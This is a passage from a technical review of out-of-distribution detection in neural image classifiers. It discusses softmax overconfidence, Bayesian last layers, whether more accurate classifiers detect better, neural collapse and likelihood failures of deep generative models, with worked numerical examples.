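where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$. Its lead over any other class $l$ is

$$\alpha \, (v_k - v_l)^\top x + a_k - a_l$$

The first term grows without limit and the offsets stay fixed, so the probability of class $k$ tends to 1. In a two-class network where $(v_k - v_l)^\top x$ is 0.5 and $a_k - a_l$ is $-1$, the probability of class $k$ is 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.982 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$.

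The proof fails if two classes tie for the highest score, for example because the network's output is constant in that region. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network. They attribute the high confidence far from the training data to the architecture, and show that in radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, the probabilities become nearly equal there.

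The theorem is about MSP and doesn't determine what happens to the maximum logit or the energy score, because the top logit can fall while its lead over the other logits grows.

It also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks gave it a top probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they moved the pixel values back into the allowed range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a top probability above 95%, so networks can label noise confidently even when it is a valid image.

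On ordinary OOD photographs, however, the same CIFAR-10 network had a high average top probability, but a lower one than on familiar pictures. The average was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 0.800 on house numbers, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 and 0.738 on classrooms. MSP had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.87 on all three OOD sets. These results are closer to what the familiarity hypothesis predicts than to the limit in the theorem.

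### Epistemic uncertainty

A common reply to these problems is that MSP measures the wrong kind of uncertainty and Bayesian methods can measure the right kind. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, and updates it with the training data to get a new distribution, called the posterior. Deep ensembles approximate this with less computation by training several networks from different random starting weights.

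With many plausible networks $\theta$, the uncertainty of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks disagree.

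Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies a picture as cat or dog. If both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The MSP of the averaged probabilities is 0.5 in both cases. A detector that uses only the epistemic part can therefore accept an ambiguous picture, which avoids one of the two failures Li and colleagues describe.

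The other failure remains unless the networks disagree about OOD inputs, and Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement is not guaranteed. They say that with unlimited ID data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty must measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a small example of this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, and they differ on every input. Once the data shows which one is right, no disagreement remains on any input, familiar or unfamiliar.

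Li and colleagues also tested the argument by training a last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of an ImageNet ResNet-18. They estimated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until the Bayesian layer detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ordinary last layer.

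Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, report that with at most 5,000 training examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10, Bayesian scores detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the corresponding ordinary scores. We would expect this if epistemic uncertainty is most useful when data is scarce.

### What a Bayesian last layer can repair

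Being Bayesian about the last layer does limit the runaway confidence of ReLU networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse a two-class network whose last-layer weights have mean $m$ and covariance $S$. The top probability is approximately the logistic function $\sigma(|z|) = 1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$ of

$$z(x) = \frac{m^\top h(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} \, h(x)^\top S \, h(x)}}$$

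When the features grow by a large factor, the numerator and denominator grow by about the same factor, so $z$ approaches a finite limit and the probability stays below 1.

A confidence limit below 1 is not enough for detection, because a distant input can still score higher than an ID input. Suppose an ID input has $m^\top h = 4$ and $h^\top S h = 4$. An ordinary last layer gives it a top probability of 0.982, and the Bayesian one gives it 0.924. If the features become 100 times larger, the ordinary probability rises to practically 1 and the Bayesian one to 0.960.

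The correction is also smallest for weak features, because halving every feature divides $h^\top S h$ by four. If novel objects mostly produce weak features, as in the familiarity hypothesis, they have little epistemic uncertainty of this kind.

The experimental results are consistent with this. For a CIFAR-10 network, the Bayesian last layer raised the AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000 on noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, but only from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on scenes. For an MNIST network, even the scaled noise remained undetected, with an AUROC of 0.096. Kristiadi and colleagues had also used noise images to choose the width of the prior, so the gains on noise did not come from in-distribution data alone.

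### When the data leaves weights undetermined

In the earlier example with a constant input, $x_2$ is 0 in every training example, so even unlimited ID data provides no information about its weight $w_2$. The argument from unlimited data doesn't apply here, because it assumes that ID data eventually determines the whole network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove that the posterior for such a weight is identical to its prior, provided that the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. They extend this result to any direction in which the training inputs never vary.

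Suppose the prior for $w_2$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the data has fixed $w_1$ at 1.5. For the input (2, 0), every network in the posterior computes a feature of 3. For (2, 50), the features have mean 3 and standard deviation 5. If the boundary between the classes is at 0, about 27% of the networks assign this second input to a different class from the rest. This disagreement remains however many training examples there are, so Li and colleagues' argument fails here.

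Their last-layer experiment could not have shown this because it kept the encoder fixed, and no distribution over last-layer weights can recover a difference that the encoder has removed.

Ordinary deep ensembles usually fail to detect the unfamiliar input too, because weight decay shrinks $w_2$ toward zero in every member. Without weight decay, the members keep their different starting values of $w_2$ and can disagree about (2, 50), which helps identify it as unfamiliar.

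Izmailov and colleagues, who measured accuracy rather than detection, found that this sensitivity makes Bayesian networks lose accuracy under harmless covariate shifts. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was 44% accurate and an ordinary one was 69% accurate, although the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points better on the original pictures. They proposed a prior that keeps weights small in the directions where the training data doesn't vary. This prior improves accuracy, but it should also suppress the disagreement that a detector could use.

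Inputs that are exactly constant in the training data are a special case, although the black border pixels in MNIST are a real example. If an input varies even slightly, unlimited data can determine its weight. The model's behavior away from the data then depends on which functions the prior allows.

D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions and correspond to infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks. With the RBF kernel, a standard choice, function values are strongly correlated at nearby inputs and almost independent at distant ones. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance $d$ from it is $1 - e^{-d^2}$ for a length scale of 1. This is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3, so uncertainty is high wherever there is no data nearby.

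The argument from unlimited data partly applies even to this example, because functions drawn from this distribution are so smooth that knowing one exactly over an interval would in principle determine it everywhere. With any realistic amount of data, though, the uncertainty remains.

The priors that correspond to common ReLU networks lack this property. D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits with exact Bayesian inference, and found that one in-distribution digit had much higher uncertainty than an out-of-distribution picture of clothing. The inference was exact, so a better approximation would not fix the problem.

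A prior that suits detection can be worse for prediction. On data from a repeating pattern, a prior that allowed only repeating functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the repeating-function prior was confident far outside the training range, because it assumed the pattern continued there.

Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from modelling epistemic uncertainty on top of features that detect familiarity. They suggest that a substantial improvement would require the members of an ensemble to learn different representations.

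## Whether a better classifier is a better detector

The obvious way to get a different representation is to train a better classifier. If detection improved along with accuracy, ordinary progress in image recognition would gradually make the mismatch between the two objectives matter little in practice. Krumpl and colleagues describe the idea that better classifiers are better detectors as a widely held assumption. Good evidence supports it, though most of that evidence comes from comparing networks of different sizes and designs.

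### The evidence for accuracy

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at rejecting inputs from unseen ones. For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network on some classes and held out the rest. They trained on six of the ten classes for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and on 20 of the 200 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared ordinary cross-entropy training, with MSP as the score, to two versions of a more elaborate method built for unseen classes. Across datasets and methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unseen ones had a correlation of 0.95. One would expect the opposite if a strong classifier fitted its features so closely to the known classes that it could no longer notice new ones.

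Some of that correlation probably comes from the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and new digits are fairly easy to detect, while both tasks are harder on TinyImageNet. Accuracy and detection would therefore correlate across datasets even if improving a classifier on one dataset did nothing for detection.

The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every network was trained on the same 1,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues tested networks from several families on two sets of 1,000 unseen classes each, drawn from a larger version of ImageNet. The "Hard" classes were similar in meaning to the training classes, and the "Easy" classes were less similar. The correlation between classification accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 on the Hard set and 0.63 on the Easy set. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its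 pretraining had included pictures of the supposedly unseen classes.

They also used the correlation to improve detection. They trained the plain classifier for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, and scored inputs by the maximum logit instead of MSP. It then achieved the best results reported up to then on four of the six standard benchmarks. With the same improvements, the best specialised method performed almost the same as the plain classifier.

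Their explanation relies on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Cross-entropy training encourages calibration on known classes. If a lower test error means a network is closer to the minimum of the loss, a better classifier's low confidence should be a more reliable warning. But this also depends on unseen classes getting low confidence, which calibration on known classes does not guarantee.

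### Accuracy from a new training recipe

Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) but different training methods, which included various augmentations, adversarial training, contrastive pretraining and modern recipes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight OOD sets that ranged from near-OOD objects to handwritten digits and synthetic test images.

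Detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. The correlation was −0.082 above that level and 0.04 over all networks.

The decline above the baseline is larger than −0.082 suggests. That coefficient appears to pool the results of individual detectors and test sets, whose own differences drown out most of the trend. If one first averages each network's AUROC over detectors and test sets, the published figures for the 26 networks above 76.19% give a rank correlation of about −0.5. A few of the averages show how little accuracy determines:

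| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest setting | 54.6% | 0.706 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 0.790 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.9% | 0.743 |

The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, is among the worst at detection. MixUp and AugMix, two augmentation methods, produce equally accurate networks with quite different AUROCs.

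The rising half of the curve may also be misleading, because it consists mainly of adversarially trained networks, which learn from pictures altered to cause misclassification. This training lowers accuracy but also shrinks the differences between logits, so it may harm detection for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A network trained only on pictures with artificially altered styles had a mean AUROC of 0.847 with 60.2% accuracy, higher than the 0.799 of an adversarially trained network with 62.9% accuracy.

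### How a recipe narrows the logits

MixUp trains a network on blends of two pictures. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the target probabilities are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and splits the label in proportion to area. Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it over all classes. All three methods discourage the correct logit from becoming much larger than the others.

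With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead grows, without limit. With label smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other. The loss is then lowest when the lead is

$$\ln \frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

and any larger lead makes it worse.

Krumpl and colleagues report that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features, leaves fewer of them active and narrows the distribution of the maximum logit, so that ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Narrowing alone can't fully explain the harm to detection, because halving every logit would leave the ranking by maximum logit, and hence the AUROC, unchanged. Detection gets worse when the logits of familiar pictures fall by a larger proportion than those of unfamiliar ones. Suppose maximum logits average 20 for ID and 12 for OOD pictures, and both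 are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If a new training recipe lowers the averages to 9 and 7 and the standard deviation to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.76.

If this account is right, detectors that depend on the size of logits or activations should lose the most performance, and they mostly do. ReAct clips activations and SCALE rescales them before computing the energy score, and both perform much worse once a network's accuracy exceeds the baseline. GRAM, which compares correlations between features in many layers with those seen in training, barely gets worse. Despite its drop, SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, with GRAM second.

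In one analysis, the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. Many detectors perform best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, probably because their designers developed them on it.

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Vaze and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation among ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, so that correlation reflects accuracy gained from a larger network. Krumpl and colleagues studied accuracy gained from a different training recipe at a fixed network size. Vaze and colleagues also changed the recipe, and even included label smoothing in their improved baseline, but they did so with a small network whose accuracy could still improve a lot. That would put it on the rising side of the curve, if the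 curve carries over to other networks and datasets.

### Whether detectors only find mistakes

Accuracy could also help detection in a rather mechanical way. Classifiers tend to be unsure about the ID pictures they get wrong, and a detector easily confuses these with OOD pictures. A more accurate classifier has fewer of them. The AUROC divides exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \, A_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

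Here $a$ is the accuracy, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for telling correctly classified ID pictures from OOD pictures, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured both, along with how well each detector tells right answers from wrong ones within the ID data:

| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
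|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Part of MSP's performance comes from detecting misclassified inputs, but none of GRAM's does, because GRAM cannot distinguish correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones and detects OOD inputs equally well against either group.

By the same formula, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% while keeping the other MSP figures fixed would add 0.05 × 0.23, or about 0.012, to the AUROC. The TorchVision 2 network is 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the AugMix network, but its mean AUROC is 0.154 lower. The recipe's effect on the features and logits matters far more than the smaller number of mistakes.

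Both $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ rise and then fall as accuracy increases, and networks that do well on one tend to do well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.87. So the decline isn't confined to difficult pictures.

### Detection can peak before training ends

Detection can also get worse during a single training run while classification is still improving. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, measured the energy score's FPR@95 throughout 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. Detection was best at around epoch 60 and then got worse. The loss on test pictures was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, other learning-rate schedules and CIFAR-100.

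After epoch 60, the network became more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and their scores moved closer together. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the training pictures the network still misclassified at epoch 60 and learned only later were atypical examples of their class. Their explanation is that a network learns typical examples first, then memorises the atypical ones to bring the training error to zero.

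For example, suppose a network has learned to recognize cats from whiskers, ears and fur, but one training picture shows a cat as a dark blur behind a curtain. To label it correctly, the network has to raise the "cat" logit in response to some combination of blur and curtain, which can also occur in pictures with no cat. In support of this explanation, Zhu and colleagues tuned networks on the typical and atypical pictures separately and found that continued training on the atypical ones may impair detection.

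Their remedy is to make a finished network forget. They delete a small random share of its weights, which mostly damages its answers on atypical pictures, and record the average training loss $\hat{\ell}$ of the damaged network. They then fine-tune the original network $f$ to minimise

$$|\ell(f) - \hat{\ell}| + \hat{\ell}$$

where $\ell(f)$ is its own training loss. If the finished network's loss is practically zero and the damaged one's is 0.1, fine-tuning pushes the loss up until it reaches 0.1 and then holds it there. Ordinary early stopping would need someone to choose the right epoch, and the best epoch for detection is visible only with OOD data. The mask replaces that choice with a target computed from ID data, although its size remains a setting to choose.

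On CIFAR-10, forgetting cut the average FPR@95 of the energy score from 43% to 33% and raised the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.937. On CIFAR-100, FPR@95 fell only from 78% to 74%, the AUROC did not improve, and accuracy dropped from 75% to 65%. A second version avoids the loss of accuracy by learning which weights to switch off for detection and keeping the full network for classification. On CIFAR-100, its FPR@95 was 72% and its AUROC was slightly lower than the original network's.

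The results for CIFAR-10 on individual OOD sets suggest that memorisation explains only some detection failures. Forgetting reduced FPR@95 from 57% to 42% on textures and from 59% to 46% on iNaturalist's wildlife pictures. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, FPR@95 stayed at 55% and AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.883. Memorising atypical examples may explain why a network accepts a texture as a frog, but apparently not why it accepts a new kind of object that resembles those it was trained on.

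### The four properties of neural collapse

Training far beyond the point where a network fits its examples also rearranges the representation. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list the four properties of neural collapse:

1. The features of each class concentrate around the class mean, with almost no variation left within a class.
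2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
3. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

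The degree of collapse varies across networks and layers. Harun and colleagues measure it mainly with a number called NC1, which compares the variation within classes to the variation between them. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

There are plausible arguments that collapse helps detection and that it hurts. If the network maps all cats to one point and all trucks to another, an input that lands in the empty space between them stands out. But a network that maps every cat to one point has learned to ignore differences between cats, and it may also ignore the difference between a cat and a lynx.

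### Evidence that collapse helps

Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes. For each layer, they measured collapse, how well the energy score detected four OOD datasets using that layer, and how well the layer's features transferred. They measured transfer by training a new classifier on the features and testing how accurately it labeled the classes of the OOD datasets. Stronger collapse went with better detection (correlation 0.77) and worse transfer (correlation −0.60).

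However, the correlation might partly reflect depth rather than collapse, since a network's deeper layers are also closer to the labels and usually better at telling the known classes apart.

Since one layer could not serve both purposes, Harun and colleagues built two spaces. The encoder gets an extra loss that discourages collapse. For a batch of $N$ feature vectors, each rescaled to length one and written $\bar{z}_n$, the loss is

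$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \log \min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \rVert$$

It falls as each vector moves away from its nearest neighbour, and it grows without limit if two vectors coincide. Behind the encoder sits a projector of two layers, whose weights stay frozen in the symmetric arrangement that collapse produces. The system classifies and detects from the projector's output and transfers from the encoder's. FPR@95 and the error on new classes, averaged over eight OOD datasets, were:

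| Network and features | NC1 | FPR@95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary training | 0.77 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| VGG17, new method, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, new method, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary training | 2.47 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, new method, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, new method, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

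Within each new network, the collapsed projector detects unfamiliar inputs better than the encoder, while the encoder transfers better, as intended. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

Collapse tracks detection less consistently across networks. The ordinary VGG17 is much more collapsed than the new encoder but detects worse. The small transformer's projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary transformer but detects better. When Harun and colleagues widened the VGG17's projector, NC1 fell to 0.32 but FPR@95 rose to 69.7%. With a projector of one layer instead of two, NC1 was 0.38 and FPR@95 was 87.4%. The projector improves detection in a way that NC1 only partly measures.

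The baseline is also surprisingly weak, since its FPR@95 of 94.9% is about what random scores would give. All these networks used label smoothing of 0.1. If that damaged the energy score in the way Krumpl and colleagues describe for other regularisation, part of the projector's gain would come from repairing the damage.

The projector computes its output from the encoder's features alone, so by the total variation bound, ID and OOD inputs are at least as far apart in the encoder as in the projector. Yet the energy score accepts 87.6% of OOD inputs in the encoder and only 65.1% in the projector. Collapse must therefore have put existing signal into a form the energy score could use, since it cannot have added any here. The encoder's lower error on new classes suggests that some other information was lost between the encoder and the projector.

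### Evidence that collapse hurts

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) varied feature collapse directly by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss that penalises the distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. The detector uses a small network to combine the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, the similarity to the closest class mean and the entropy of the prediction. Ray trained this network on CIFAR-10 images, noise and some images of house numbers, so the detector had seen examples of two of its three OOD types.

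CenterLoss tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, from 2.5 to 7.5, and raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

A drop of 0.012 is small, and Ray ran the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss, differing only in their random seeds, ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The single run without it scored higher than all five. The results on 50 CIFAR-100 classes, which the detector had never seen in any form, are stronger evidence than this average. There, the five runs averaged 0.893 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the run without CenterLoss reached 0.908. On house numbers, a change of seed could easily produce the difference.

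Ray suggests two reasons for the harm. Tight clusters may compress the region between classes, leaving less room to detect an unfamiliar input there, or they may make the covariance matrix unstable, so that the Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable. The experiment does not distinguish between them. If the second is right, the problem is the score, and a different score might benefit from the same features. CenterLoss also targets only the first property of neural collapse. It pulls each class together without pushing the class means apart, whereas the frozen projector of Harun and colleagues builds in the symmetric arrangement.

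Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, blame collapse for a different failure. They noticed that nearest-neighbour detection, which works well on many difficult OOD sets, can do poorly on plain ones. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 31% of handwritten digits as familiar at the usual threshold. They divide the feature space into a principal subspace, the directions along which the training features vary most, and a residual subspace, the remaining directions. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the variance in the principal subspace was 490 times that in the residual subspace, compared with 28 times for CIFAR-10.

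They argue that variation in the large directions masks differences in the small ones. Suppose an ID input's distance from its nearest neighbours averages 0.20 in the principal subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.01 in the residual subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A digit lies at the same principal distance but at a residual distance of 0.04. This raises the total distance only from 0.200 to 0.204, which is well within ordinary variation. In the residual subspace alone, the digit is 15 standard deviations further out than the average ID input.

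Their detector, D-KNN, therefore computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each subspace, expresses each in standard deviations of the ID distances, and averages the two. On the WideResNet for CIFAR-100, this reduced FPR@95 for digits from 31.3% to 2.3% and the average over seven OOD sets from 37% to 27%. On ImageNet, the average fell only from 57% to 55%, and FPR@95 for textures rose from 12% to 16%.

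The experiments show that the residual subspace contains signal that the plain distance misses, but they don't quite show that collapse is the cause. Most of the variance in a collapsed principal subspace lies between classes, and this variance cancels in the distance because a nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same class. In the example, the remaining within-class variation of 0.05 hides the digit, and complete collapse would remove that variation.

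In some of Peng and colleagues' own comparisons, though, the networks they describe as more collapsed were better at detecting OOD inputs. They describe larger networks as closer to full collapse, yet on CIFAR-100 the plain nearest-neighbour score accepted 37% of OOD inputs with the WideResNet and 69% with a ResNet-18. They also describe supervised contrastive networks as more collapsed than ordinary ones, but on CIFAR-10 these accepted 11% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 30% for an ordinary network, and even the digits were easier to detect.

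### Testing a reconciliation

A theorem from the same paper helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose the detection scores of ID inputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the average OOD score is at least $\Delta$ away from the average ID score. With a threshold halfway between, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged is at most

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, the limit is 4%. If collapse halves $\sigma$ and leaves $\Delta$ alone, the limit falls to 1%. If it halves both, the limit stays at 4%. Peng and colleagues assume that $\Delta$ stays above some fixed value as the classes tighten, which is the point in dispute.

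Whether it does could depend on where an OOD input differs from the training data. If the input lands between the clusters, inside the class subspace, tighter clusters should make it easier to detect, because the class means stay far apart while the spread around them shrinks. If it differs only in directions outside the class subspace, the training that tightens the clusters can also suppress those directions, as in domain-sensitivity collapse, and $\Delta$ shrinks along with $\sigma$. Collapse would then make the first kind of input easier to detect and the second kind harder, and each study's conclusion would hold for the inputs it tested.

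The results of Harun and colleagues are consistent with this. The energy score depends almost entirely on the class subspace, so it should benefit from the empty space between clusters.

Ray's results fit this account badly, because new objects from CIFAR-100 became harder to detect even though they are the kind of input that should land between the classes of CIFAR-10. Tight clusters may leave plenty of room between them, but a new object won't necessarily land there. An encoder that has learned to map every cat to one point may well map a lynx to the same point.

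The digits must differ from the training data inside the class subspace as well as outside it. Adding the residual distance made them easy to detect, which suggests a difference outside the subspace. On the same network, the plain energy score, which depends little on differences outside the subspace, accepted only 0.01% of them, so they must also differ inside it. The digits may activate the network's features only weakly, which would lower the energy score but be lost when the nearest-neighbour score rescales the features.

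The choice of score clearly matters a great deal. These are the shares of OOD inputs that four scores accepted on that one WideResNet, whose degree of collapse was of course the same throughout:

| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31% | 42% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 44% |

The energy score is nearly perfect on digits and poor on house numbers. Mahalanobis distance accepts every digit but only half as many house numbers as energy does. Differences this large could easily reverse a finding about collapse, and the studies that disagree used different scores. For example, Krumpl and colleagues found supervised contrastive training among the worst for detection when they averaged over 21 detectors, while Peng and colleagues found that it lowered the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 on ImageNet from 57%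 to 43%.

The studies also changed collapse in different ways. Harun and colleagues compared layers and added a frozen projector, Ray added a penalty to the training loss, and Peng and colleagues mostly compared scores on a given network. So the split between inputs inside and outside the class subspace may be part of the answer, but the present evidence can't separate its effect from those of layer and score. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks to different degrees of collapse and measure, for each OOD set, how $\Delta$ changes relative to $\sigma$ inside and outside the class subspace.

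## Training without labels

Label smoothing, memorised examples and tight class clusters all affect detection through the labels a network has to fit, so training without labels might avoid these problems. A density model estimates each picture's probability density under the training distribution, which can serve directly as a detection score. A self-supervised encoder learns features from a task built from the pictures themselves, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, and a detector then measures distances between the features.

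### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

Training a density model raises the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training pictures. Unfamiliar pictures should then have a low density, and in 1994 Bishop proposed using low density to flag them.

Surprisingly, a deep generative model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar pictures than to the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a model that turns pictures into simple random noise through invertible steps and can therefore compute their density exactly. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.464, while pictures of house numbers, which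 the model was not trained on, averaged 2.389. With 3,072 pixel values per picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture.

A model trained on clothing pictures also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, at 1.833 and 2.958 bits per dimension respectively, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Two other kinds of density model had the same problem. It lasted throughout training, so early stopping would not have helped. When the datasets were swapped, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data is "simpler" than the training data.

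A perfect density model can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example of a narrow bell curve of OOD values inside a wider ID one. With thousands of pixel values, even a modest difference in spread is enough. Suppose each ID picture consists of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD pictures differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.5. The ID density depends only on a picture's squared length (the sum of its squared values) and falls as that length grows. Squared lengths average 3,072 for ID pictures, with a standard deviation of 78, and 768 for OOD pictures. Practically every OOD picture therefore has a higher density than every ID picture, and the AUROC is close to 0.

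### Typicality or misestimation

In that example the densest point is the all-zero picture, which looks nothing like a sample. Nearly all samples have a length of about 55, because there are far more pictures at that length than near zero. Statisticians call the region where the samples fall the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that house numbers have a high density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but lie outside its typical set. The paper's test flags inputs whose log density is far from the training average in either direction. It would separate the two sources in the example almost perfectly, and it succeeded on several of the real dataset pairs where plain density had failed.

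Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on what one measures. In the example, the average of a picture's 3,072 values is close to 0 for nearly every sample, so the all-zero picture is typical when judged by its average instead of its length.

Zhang and colleagues, who proved that no detector can beat chance against every OOD distribution, reject the typicality explanation. That explanation requires house numbers to be possible, if rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They find it more reasonable to assume that sampling from that distribution would never produce one. In that case, the true density of a house number is zero, and the high density the model assigns it is an error.

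A model can generate excellent pictures and still be useless as a detector, because a tiny error in its probabilities can rank OOD pictures above ID ones. Suppose a million pictures are ID, all equally likely, and 100 others are OOD. A model assigns 0.01% of the total probability to the OOD pictures and the rest to the ID pictures, split equally within each group. Each OOD picture then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any ID picture, so the AUROC is 0. Yet only one in 10,000 of the model's samples is OOD, and its average log-likelihood on ID data is −13.8156, compared with −13.8155 for a model without the error.

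On this view, the typicality test works because it compensates for a known error by treating suspiciously high densities as a warning. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test the assumption that the datasets never overlap, but they have evidence that the training objective allows such errors. When they trained a density model to assign lower density to particular OOD images, its likelihood on ID data did not suffer. The two solutions did equally well on the likelihood objective, much as different energy scores can give the same cross-entropy.

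### A worse model can be a better detector

Even a perfect density model can be worse at detecting OOD inputs than an inaccurate one. Li and colleagues show this with their two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for ID values and on 2 for OOD values. The density model is a third bell curve with the same standard deviation, centred on $\mu$, so it scores values higher the closer they are to $\mu$.

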